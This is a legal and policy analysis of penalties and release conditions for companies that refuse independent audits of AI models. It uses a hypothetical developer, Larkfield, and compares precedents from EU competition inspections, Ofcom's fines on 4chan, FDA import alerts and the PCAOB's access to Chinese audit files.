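The case closest to AI is xAI's challenge to the training-data law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning that the summaries help customers compare models and are therefore commercial speech. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing". At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit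 judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the court's recent rulings on climate and drug pricing, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

None of this is settled. The dissenting judge in *Sanchez* would have blocked the requirement that companies report their own emissions as well, because he didn't think investors' interest in information was enough to make it commercial speech. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* suggests that a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court could take up the dispute.

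A legislature can avoid most of the compelled-speech problem by having the evaluator report to the regulator and the regulator publish the findings, so that the company doesn't have to say anything. The FRONTIER Act instead makes the developer publish the IVO's judgment of its safeguards, in redacted form, which gives the developer an unnecessary ground for challenging the law. National Law Review's *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow* argues that the law can require a board to know things that the government can't make the company say.

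Requiring an audit before release could raise a separate speech objection when a developer wants to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech, and a rule that requires official permission before publication is especially hard to defend. A court might not treat weights like source code, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads. The objection is much weaker when a company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it.

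### Fines and hearings

The Seventh Amendment gives defendants in many federal civil cases the right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't fine a hedge fund manager for fraud in its own tribunal. The Court gave the most weight to the remedy, because civil penalties are a form of punishment, and historically courts with juries imposed such punishment.

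The Court limited the effect of *Jarkesy* in June 2026, in a case about fines on phone companies for mishandling location data. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T $57 million without a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because the order wasn't binding. AT&T could have refused to pay, and the government would then have had to prove its case to a jury from the beginning. The Court noted that an unpaid order carried no interest or extra penalty, and that the agency couldn't hold nonpayment against the company in other matters.

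A regulator could argue that it needs no jury to fine Larkfield for refusing an audit. The Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies decide cases under statutes that don't resemble any traditional lawsuit. Refusing an audit has no obvious common-law equivalent, unlike the securities fraud in *Jarkesy*, which resembles ordinary fraud. But the Court warned in *Jarkesy* against stretching that exception, so it is safer to require the government to sue in court.

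The drawback is delay, which weakens a fine. The Justice Department has five years to sue over an unpaid FCC fine and may decide not to. States have more freedom because the Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment's jury right to them, but their own constitutions may require a jury.

An injunction is quicker, because a judge can order Larkfield to admit an evaluator without a jury trial. Precedent also supports acting before a full hearing. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a Massachusetts law that suspended the license of a driver who refused a breath test before holding any hearing, partly because the driver could get one promptly afterwards. A legislature could similarly authorize a short suspension of a model's release. Larkfield would lose far more in a week than a driver does, so a court might require at least a brief hearing first.

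The EU has no civil jury requirement, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a company to a hearing before the Commission takes a decision against it. In *Solvay* (2011), the Court of Justice cancelled fines on a chemicals company because the Commission had lost part of the file and hadn't heard the company before readopting its decisions. The implementing regulation allows 21 days for a reply to preliminary findings, a short delay that reduces the Commission's risk of losing a case that way.

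### Drafting a refusal penalty that survives

For a US statute, these cases favor a penalty with the following features:

1. Access is a condition of registration, and the duty covers models that a company releases or keeps using after a stated date.
2. A published plan decides which models to test, so officials can't pick on a company they dislike.
3. Each order names the checkpoint, tools, duration and kinds of access. Judge Bernal rejected xAI's complaint of vagueness partly because the training-data law listed what a summary must include.
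4. The developer preserves the model and has, say, ten days to object before a judge. If it loses, fines run from the original deadline unless the objection was reasonable.
5. The regulator can ask the same judge for an order to admit the evaluator and, if the company keeps using the model, to restrict it. Fines follow in a lawsuit with a jury available.
6. The evaluator owes the company confidentiality, and the regulator publishes the scores.
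7. The duty to be tested stands in a separate clause from any duty to publish.

The last feature protects the audit if the company wins its free speech claim. After *Sanchez*, a lower court has to decide whether California's emissions law can survive without the part about suppliers and customers, even though the law expressly says that its valid parts should survive. If an AI law tied its tests closely to a publication rule, a developer could defeat both by challenging only the publication rule.

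## Do fines and personal liability make companies admit inspectors?

Fines seem to work on companies that have offices and money within the regulator's reach, and often fail on companies that have neither there. Under EU competition law, the European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstructing an inspection, and up to 10% for the cartel that inspectors are looking for. The Commission has nevertheless caught few companies obstructing, probably because inspectors can enter with police help and find the same evidence elsewhere. The internet forum 4chan ignored a UK regulator's demands for information and appears to have paid none of its fines, which exceed £500,000. Making executives personally liable might add pressure, but there is little evidence about its effect.

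### A broken seal and deleted messages

In May 2006, Commission officials searched the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German power company, for evidence of anticompetitive agreements. They couldn't finish in a day, so they locked some documents in a room and put a plastic seal on the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears if someone peels it off. Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach* mentions glue around the seal's edges, which may mean someone had tried to stick it back.

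The European Commission fined E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a room, and the company appealed twice without success. E.ON suggested that vibrations, humidity, a strong cleaning product or the seal's age might explain the marks on the seal. According to Pinsent Masons, 20 other keys to the room were in circulation. In *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that once the Commission had evidence of a broken seal, E.ON needed its own evidence to challenge it and couldn't merely suggest that the seal might have been defective.

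The same approach would suit a preserved AI model. If its cryptographic hash no longer matched the one the developer had given the regulator, the developer would have to explain why, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what had changed.

The €38 million was 0.14% of E.ON's turnover, so its turnover was about €27 billion. The maximum fine for breaking the seal was about €270 million, and the maximum for a cartel was about €2.7 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the cartel maximum when it found that €38 million was not excessive. In a separate case in 2009, the Commission fined E.ON €553 million for dividing gas markets with a French company, and a court later cut the fine to €320 million.

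In 2023 the European Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company, and asked to see some employees' phones. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains that a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning of the inspection. Inspectors discovered the deletion with forensic software. IFF immediately admitted it and helped restore the messages the same day.

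The Commission set the fine at 0.3% of IFF's turnover because the deletion was deliberate, the employee was senior and a target of the investigation, and nobody had told the inspectors about it. It then halved the fine to €15.9 million because IFF cooperated. The maximum fine for a cartel would have been about €1.06 billion, or 67 times as much.

The European Commission said such fines should ensure that it does "not pay off" to risk a fine for obstruction in order to avoid a larger one for the underlying offense. But its fines have stayed well below even the 1% maximum:

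| Company | What it did | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON, 2008 | Broke a seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux, 2011 | Broke a seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors, 2012 | Used a blocked email account and diverted incoming mail | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| IFF, 2024 | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |
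| Eurofield, 2025 | Gave incomplete answers | About €172,000 | 0.21% |

### Why don't more companies obstruct inspections?

Suppose a company expects a fine of 10% of turnover if inspectors find evidence of a cartel, and 1% if it keeps them from finding any. The reasoning behind the refusal threshold implies that it should obstruct whenever it puts the chance of a cartel finding above 10%. The Commission chose a fine of 0.3% for IFF before the discount, which would lower the threshold to 3%. Many cartel members must put the chance far higher than that when inspectors arrive.

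But a company usually can't keep inspectors out. If it resists, the EU country where it is located has to help the inspectors, with police if necessary. The company can still hide or destroy evidence, but it has only hours to do so, while inspectors are in the building with forensic software. Even if it succeeds, copies of the deleted messages may survive on the phones of other cartel members. The first member to confess can also escape its cartel fine entirely, so each has reason to worry that another will talk. Obstruction therefore offers only a modest chance of avoiding the larger fine.

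The Commission can also punish obstruction by increasing a later cartel fine. It cites three cases in which it did so, over industrial bags, road bitumen and professional videotapes. In the videotape case it raised Sony's fine by 30% because one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents. If a cartel fine would otherwise be 5% of turnover, a 30% increase adds 1.5% of turnover, more than the maximum fine for obstruction alone.

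The Commission can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses an inspection. At the full rate, that adds up to 1% of annual turnover after 73 days and 10% after two years, so a long refusal can cost as much as the fine for the cartel.

The short list of fines may still understate how common obstruction is, because it omits any company that destroyed evidence without being caught. The number of such companies is unknown.

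A company may also let inspectors in and then fail to cooperate. In July 2026 the Commission accused the online marketplace Temu of obstructing a four-day inspection in Dublin the previous December (Avcioglu, 2026, *European Commission accuses Temu of obstructing foreign subsidies inspection*). Its preliminary view is that Temu did not properly answer basic requests about who ran its EU operations, how its computer systems worked and where certain records were. The inspection concerned foreign subsidies rather than a cartel, but the maximum fine is again 1% of turnover, in this case the turnover of Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings. The accusation came nearly eight months after the inspection, and Temu can still contest it.

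Written requests are easier to evade than inspections, but each can expose gaps in the other. The Commission compared a reply from Eurofield, which sold artificial turf, with documents seized in raids and found the reply incomplete, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Procedural Compliance*. Freshfields' *The European Commission issues first ever fine for providing incomplete information* adds that the company's answer to a second, binding request was also incomplete. The Commission made that request in October 2023 and fined the company in September 2025.

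Ryanair told Italy's competition authority that it did not prepare business plans for individual countries. The authority found that the airline had internal strategy documents and fined it the equivalent of $1.47 million. Ryanair said it would appeal.

### Auditors under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also has two levels of fine. A very large platform can owe up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main rules and up to 1% for refusing an inspection or giving the Commission misleading information. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover.

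The Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to data and premises. Because this is one of the Act's main rules, obstructing the auditor carries a maximum fine six times as high as refusing entry to the Commission. The difference may not have been deliberate, but it shows that a legislature can treat access as a core safety duty instead of a procedural matter.

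The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025 after a two-year investigation. Mondaq's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) describes the breaches as transparency failures. One of them was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under the Act yet for obstructing an auditor.

### Putting a manager's name on the request

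The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 adds personal liability. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a company an information notice demanding whatever Ofcom needs to do its job. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that a company may have to generate information it doesn't already hold. With seven days' notice, Ofcom can also require some companies to let an official watch their algorithms work, remotely and in real time. Such observation is closer to an audit than a document request is, though the Act concerns online content, not the capabilities of AI models.

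Failing to comply with a notice is a crime, and the most serious information offenses, such as knowingly giving false answers, carry up to two years in prison. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure compliance, and to tell that manager the possible consequences. If the company then commits an information offense, the named manager is also guilty if he or she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

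Personal liability matters because a manager may gain little from a refusal that saves the company billions. Suppose Larkfield's head of compliance earns $500,000 a year. If she refuses an audit that would cost Larkfield $4.5 billion, shareholders get most of the benefit, while she risks a criminal record. But if Larkfield's founder owns 2% of the company, the same refusal saves him $90 million. A personal fine of $1 million would hardly affect his decision, though the risk of prison might. The law should therefore hold liable the person who makes the decision, who may not be the person who signs the company's letters.

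The clearest recent example of personal liability comes from France. In August 2024, police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, and one of the charges against him concerned Telegram's refusal to give authorities information. About a month later, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests. Durov also faced more serious charges, including complicity in crimes that others committed on Telegram, so the case doesn't show whether the threat of liability for refusing information would have changed the company's policy on its own.

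A named manager is also most useful when they are in the country making the demand. A British prosecutor would struggle to reach an executive who lives in California and stays away from the UK. 4chan, which ignored Ofcom's notices, was unlikely to name a manager at all.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act would make an executive criminally liable simply for keeping an evaluator out.

### Meta sued, and 4chan sent a hamster

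In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for detailed figures on content moderation. The companies challenged the notices in court. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* reports that X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said answering would cost millions of pounds.

The High Court ruled against them on 30 October. According to Legal 500, the judges held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, as long as its decision is rational. They were willing to consider whether the cost was proportionate, but the companies hadn't shown how much the notices added to their existing costs of complying with the Act. The court did not decide how the penalties for defying a notice affect whether it is proportionate, so courts might review a law with much heavier penalties more closely.

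These companies have UK businesses to protect, and they argued in court instead of ignoring Ofcom. The dispute still took about eight months, longer than the 90-day delay Larkfield hopes to avoid by refusing an audit.

4chan took the opposite approach. It says it has no staff or equipment outside the United States, though by its own figures about 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors are in the UK. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the steps:

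1. In April 2025 Ofcom asked for 4chan's assessment of the risk from illegal content. 4chan did not reply, nor did it answer a second request, about its revenue.
2. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring both requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.
3. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000. Of this, £450,000 was for having no age checks on pornography and £50,000 for not assessing the risk from illegal content. The remaining £20,000 was for inadequate terms of service. Further daily penalties could add £800 a day until 1 June.

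4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered the March fine with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reported that 4chan had not paid the earlier fines and did not intend to comply. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that Ofcom asked for the £520,000 again in July and that Byrne replied with another hamster picture.

Ofcom has had trouble collecting from other companies too. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained that most of its early targets were small services based overseas, and that some had organized themselves to avoid enforcement. He expected larger companies to pay because they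 usually have UK assets that bailiffs can seize. Ofcom can't seek an order disrupting a company's business solely because it hasn't paid a fine, and he asked for that power.

An American court is unlikely to help Ofcom collect from 4chan. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued in Washington to stop Ofcom's enforcement, and lost in September 2026 because Ofcom has immunity as part of a foreign government. But *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) approvingly quotes the judge's point that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. The judge added that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments even when no constitutional right is at stake.

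The second point matters more for AI audits, because a developer might struggle to show that a European demand to test its model violates free speech. An American court could still decline to collect the fine because such fines are a punishment.

### What did ignoring an information request cost?

The Online Safety Act sets the same maximum fine for ignoring an information notice as for breaking a safety duty, namely £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In practice, Ofcom has fined the two very differently. The figures for 4chan come from its case page, those for an unnamed pornography provider from Ofcom (2026), and the rest from Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*:

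| Provider | Fines for safety failures | Fine for ignoring information requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan | £520,000 | £20,000 |
| Pornography provider, September 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 |
| Web Prime | £400,000 | £30,000 |
| Provider of Porntrex | £250,000 | £35,000 |
| Cyberitic | £50,000 | £20,000 |

The safety fines were between 2.5 and 26 times as large. The AI Act also sets the same maximum fine for refusing a test as for breaking a safety rule, but judging by the British figures, equal maximums may not lead to equal fines. A legislature that wants refusal to cost as much as a breach should probably set a minimum fine for refusal or tell the regulator how to calculate it.

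The small size of the fines for ignoring Ofcom did limited harm to enforcement in these cases. Anyone could visit the websites and see that they had no age checks, so the companies still got the larger fine for that. If nobody can test a developer's model, its breach may stay hidden, and a small fine for refusing an audit could be the only one it pays.

### A single fine, a daily penalty and contempt of court

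A single fine may deter a company from refusing inspectors, but once the regulator has set the amount, the company can pay it and keep refusing at no extra cost. A daily penalty gives the company a continuing reason to comply, provided that it is large enough and doesn't stop too soon. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that 4chan's penalty for ignoring the two notices reached its maximum of £6,000 after 60 days. From mid-December 2025, continuing to ignore them did not increase the penalty.

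In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft, a much richer company, to give competitors technical information about its software. It was not satisfied with what Microsoft supplied, and in 2006 it fined the company €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days. In 2008 it added €899 million for the period that followed, which a court later reduced to €860 million. Microsoft did not fully comply until October 2007, more than three years after the original order.

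The daily fine of €1.5 million may have been too low to hurry Microsoft. It was less than 2% of the company's revenue in 2006, which was about $120 million a day. Mondaq describes a harsher penalty in Turkey, where the competition authority fined the biotechnology company Novonesis 0.1% of its turnover for misleading information and a further 0.05% for each day that the company failed to correct the information. At that daily rate, a company would owe 1% of its annual turnover after 20 days.

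In contempt of court, by contrast, a judge first orders the company to do something, usually after hearing its objections, and then punishes it for disobeying. An American judge can raise the fines until the company obeys and can also jail an officer who knowingly causes the disobedience.

In early 2023, American prosecutors had a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter wanted to resolve a dispute about secrecy first, and missed the deadline. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of further delay, doubling every day after that. Twitter handed over the data three days late and owed $350,000. An appeals court upheld the fine.

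If Larkfield faced the same order, its total bill would pass $4.5 billion on the seventeenth day, and it would have no reason to hold out that long. A judge might stop the doubling before then, but the company couldn't count on that. Contempt is slow to start, however, because someone has to get the order first. It also requires a court with power over the company. A British judge could issue the same order against 4chan, but 4chan would probably defy that too.

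### Would these penalties open a model to testing?

The EU's competition penalties would put more pressure on Larkfield than the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, but probably not enough to make it admit inspectors. With a turnover of $60 billion, it would face a fine of up to $600 million for refusing, plus up to about $8.2 million a day, for a total of about $1.34 billion over 90 days. Larkfield would still do better to refuse if it put the chance of an adverse finding above about 30%. At the Turkish daily rate, applied to all of Larkfield's turnover, 90 days would cost $2.7 billion and the threshold would be about 60%.

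The competition cases probably make fines look more effective than they would be for AI. Once inspectors are inside an office, they can copy a phone or a filing cabinet with little help from the owner. A capability audit needs the company's computing equipment, software tools and often its engineers, so an evaluator who enters over the company's objections may not be able to test anything. Temu's alleged conduct in Dublin would obstruct an audit in a data center even more. A regulator investigating a cartel may also be able to get the same evidence from another member, but no other company has a copy of Larkfield's Heron. These are reasons to set the penalty for refusing an audit higher than competition law sets it for obstructing a raid.

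For collecting fines, the leading American developers look more like Meta than 4chan. They have European offices and customers, and a regulator could pursue money they hold or are owed there. A developer that releases its weights publicly and has no staff or income in Europe would be much harder to collect from. The AI Act requires foreign providers of the most capable models to appoint a representative in the EU. That should prevent one of the objections in Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026), that Ofcom had sent its notices by email instead of through a treaty. But the representative doesn't have to hold any of the developer's money.

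Congress could also make fines harder to collect. Two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over what the bills' supporters call censorship orders, according to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai 2026). It isn't clear whether a demand to test a model would count as a censorship order. If it did, an American developer that refused a European audit might be able to sue the regulator in a US court.

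A regulator could secure payment in advance by requiring a deposit or bank guarantee. For example, Larkfield might have to place $600 million with a European bank when it registers Heron, and lose the money if it refused a lawful test. The regulator would then not need an American court to collect it. A sum that large would be hard on small developers, so the deposit should depend on the company's size, and a court should decide any dispute before the regulator can keep the deposit.

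## What happens when a company that refuses inspection loses its market?

A company has much less reason to refuse an inspection if refusing would lose it its market, and the threat can sway even a government. Under US law, a drug factory that turns inspectors away can't sell its medicines in the country. China gave American inspectors access to its auditors' files in 2022, when about 200 Chinese companies faced expulsion from US stock exchanges. But regulators are reluctant to impose such a heavy sanction when it would also hurt patients, investors or customers, and it puts little pressure on a developer to allow audits of an AI model it doesn't sell.

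### Medicines from a closed factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories in the US and abroad that make medicines for the American market. Since 2012, refusing an inspection has had the same legal effect as failing one. Under the rule set out in the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device*, a drug is deemed adulterated if the factory's owner "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection".

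Ordinarily, a drug is adulterated if it is contaminated or comes from a factory with poor manufacturing practices. A drug from a factory that refuses inspection is also deemed adulterated, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The FDA doesn't have to show what its inspectors would have found. Nobody may ship an adulterated drug into or within the United States.

Refusing entry is also an offense, according to the statute on GovInfo. American prosecutors can do little to a factory manager in another country, but the FDA can stop the factory's goods at the US border. It does this through import alerts, under which its staff detain a firm's shipments without examining them. One alert covers firms that refuse inspection, and another covers firms with poor manufacturing practices.

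*Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008*, published by Redica, a company that sells data on inspections, found 12 FDA warning letters between 2008 and 2016 that cited a firm for delaying, denying or limiting an inspection. Seven went to firms in China and three to firms in India, and half date from 2016. The FDA put six of the 12 firms on the manufacturing alert only, three on both the manufacturing and refusal alerts, and none on the refusal alert alone.

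These numbers are too small and too old to show whether the rule deters refusals. They also exclude any firm the FDA put on an alert without sending a warning letter. All three firms on the refusal alert were also on the other alert, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty for refusing added.

The FDA also takes time to impose the ban. In February 2014 a Beijing producer of crude heparin, the raw material for a blood thinner, repeatedly barred inspectors from its production area. The FDA added the company to its import alerts in July. In June 2016 a representative of another Chinese firm declined to explain its microbiological testing, citing trade secrets, as an AI developer might. The FDA added that firm to its alerts in September.

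Some firms keep their market. Fresenius Kabi Oncology, which made cancer drugs in India, admitted removing computers and laboratory equipment during a 2013 inspection to conceal data manipulation. According to Redica, the FDA did not put the company on either alert. It pleaded guilty to hiding and destroying records and agreed to pay $50 million, but only in 2021, eight years after the inspection.

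The FDA can also exempt a drug from an import alert if a ban might cause a shortage. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had let in about 150 drugs or ingredients from banned factories since 2013. Most of those factories had presumably failed inspections rather than refused them, but banning a factory for refusing would carry the same risk of a shortage. The rule is therefore a weaker threat to a factory that makes a scarce medicine.

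A similar rule for AI would give refusing a test the same consequences as an adverse finding, so it would have to specify which finding to presume. A drug factory that fails badly enough can't sell its drugs, but a bad result for Heron might lead to anything from extra monitoring to withdrawal. One reasonable choice is to presume the worst result that the refused test could have produced. If Larkfield refused a hacking test, the regulator would treat Heron as having reached the highest threshold for hacking, but would assume nothing about its biological capabilities.

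### How China's audit files opened

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Malay Mail (2022) reported that China cited national security and confidentiality. The Accountant describes Chinese laws that limit foreign access to companies' business records and require companies to keep those records in China.

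Chinese officials did not refuse inspection outright. According to PCAOB (2021), they insisted for more than a decade that access required a cooperative agreement, while taking positions that prevented the two sides from concluding one or carrying it out.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely.
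2. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identifies the listed companies that used those firms.
3. After three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in those companies' shares on US markets.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. In the 13 months to September 2021, 15 audit firms there signed reports for 191 companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. By May 2022 the SEC had named 105 companies, including the online retailers JD.com and Pinduoduo, according to EqualOcean. A ban could not take effect before 2024, but the Senate had already passed a bill to shorten the period before a ban to two years.

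China could also avoid inspections by withdrawing its companies. On 12 August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, though many observers suspected that Beijing wanted to keep American inspectors from seeing their files.

Two weeks later China signed an agreement on access. The board had set three conditions (PCAOB, 2022). It would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete files and keep what it needed, and be able to interview anyone involved in the audits. According to the SEC's summary, which the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation reproduces, the agreement allows no withholding or redaction "for any reason".

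The board then tested whether China would keep its word. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and deliberately chose the kinds of audits China had previously kept from it, such as audits of large state-owned companies. It asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, and got both on time. An AI regulator could test a promise of access the same way, by first asking for the model or the records the developer seems least willing to share.

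CCH explains that the PCAOB withdrew its finding in December 2022, which restarted the count toward a ban. Later that month, Congress cut the period from three years to two. So the shorter deadline can't have opened the files, although the prospect of it may have helped.

### What the inspectors found

The first inspections covered eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In those seven, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work on a company's accounts or financial controls.

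That is a poor result, but the board said it was consistent with first inspections in other countries. At least on this small sample, China's long refusal was not a sign that its audits were unusually bad. It seems to have come from the government's wish to control information, not from what the auditors knew about their own work.

The bad results had much milder consequences than continued refusal would have had. No company lost its listing because its auditor did badly. An audit firm has a year to correct weaknesses in its quality control before the board makes them public, although the board can also fine or bar the firm. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, over work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China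 Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

The access has lasted four years, but American officials doubt that it is complete. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that oversight of Chinese auditors would be a main issue for the board's new members. He wanted to know whether "there is robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit*, describes suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

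In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the board to visit mainland China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior financial officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it would not lower its standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access. So far the threat of a trading ban has worked without the SEC having to impose one.

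### When a government does the refusing

The Act would have punished companies for a choice that was not fully theirs. The Chinese government blocked inspections of the files held by audit firms, but the firms' clients stood to lose their listings. A company could look for an auditor outside China, but that auditor would still have needed records that Chinese law kept in the country.

A fair defense of this is that the companies had chosen to raise money from American investors, who were relying on audits that nobody could check. The United States also had no direct way to penalize Beijing for refusing, but threatening companies that Beijing cared about worked. If Beijing had cared less about the listings, the companies and their shareholders would have suffered for a dispute they couldn't settle.

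An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose the EU demands Heron's weights and the US government forbids Larkfield to hand them over. Fining Larkfield would be unfair, because it can't obey both governments. But if the law excused Larkfield from the audit requirement too, any government could shield its developers from foreign audits by banning cooperation. The better rule is probably to waive the fine but keep Heron off the European market until someone has tested it, because the risk to Europeans is the same whether the company or its government refused.

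The two governments might also agree on where inspections happen. The PCAOB did its first inspections in Hong Kong, and European evaluators could test a model at a secure site in the United States so the weights would never leave the country.

### China's assessment before release

China already has a release condition for AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A company can't lawfully launch such a service unless it passes the assessment.

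The company does much of the testing itself. Under a 2024 technical standard, it should write at least 2,000 test questions and check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of the questions it should decline and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials can put their own questions to the model before they accept the filing.

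Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, began limited testing of its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public in late August, after it got approval. By the end of 2024, China's regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. Requiring approval before release can therefore work for many products, at least when the test is narrow and companies do most of the testing themselves.

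The assessment mainly checks a model's output for problems such as political content the government forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It is not a capability audit. Heron could pass by refusing to discuss banned subjects or write malware, even if someone who removed its safeguards could use it to break into networks. Testing for that capability takes more time and more skilled evaluators.

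### Tested, or approved?

Proposals elsewhere differ in what a developer must do before release. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require a test, while Representative Jayapal's charter plan would require government approval. Some advocates want to bar the release of a model until an independent auditor finds that it meets a set standard, and would apply this rule first to the ten or so developers that spend the most.

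Requiring a test is enough to deal with refusal, because Larkfield would lose $50 million a day while it kept evaluators out and would still face the same test at the end. Requiring approval also settles what happens after a bad result, but it needs an agreed standard of what is safe enough. A legislature that can't agree on that standard could still require the test.

Advocates also argue that requiring a test before release helps companies that want to be careful, because their rivals have to wait too. A rival in a country without the rule could still get ahead.

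### Delay when evaluators are scarce

A refusal penalty affects only developers that refuse, but a release condition can delay everyone. Suppose a regulator has five teams of evaluators and each test takes eight weeks, so the teams can test about 32 models a year. If developers finish 40 a year, eight models are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the queue keeps growing. Waiting eight weeks for a free team would cost Larkfield $2.8 billion, more than half the cost of an adverse finding, even if Heron turned out to be harmless.

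Evaluators could start earlier by testing a checkpoint during training, then run a shorter set of tests on the final version. The regulator could also charge developers for the evaluators it needs. In 1992, Congress similarly let the FDA collect fees from drug makers in return for faster reviews, and typical approval times roughly halved over the next decade. Fees can make a regulator too eager to please the companies that pay them, so the amount shouldn't depend on the audit's result.

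A deadline for the regulator would help too. If the evaluators didn't finish in, say, 60 days, the developer could release its model. Only days when the developer gives full access should count, or Larkfield could stall until the deadline passed. Some poorly tested models would be released when the regulator was busy, but without a deadline an understaffed agency could block releases across the whole industry.

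### Customers and the reluctance to act

Blocking a new model harms customers less than withdrawing one they already use. A hospital that relied on Heron to find security holes in its network would be less safe if Heron disappeared overnight. Like the FDA with a scarce medicine, a regulator might tolerate a refusal rather than withdraw the model, and a developer with many dependent customers could count on that leniency.

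The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act reduced this problem by requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company's securities after a set number of consecutive years in which the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor. But the PCAOB still decides whether it has full access, and a finding that it doesn't could eventually cause investors large losses. Some of the leniency may have moved from the SEC's decision to the PCAOB's.

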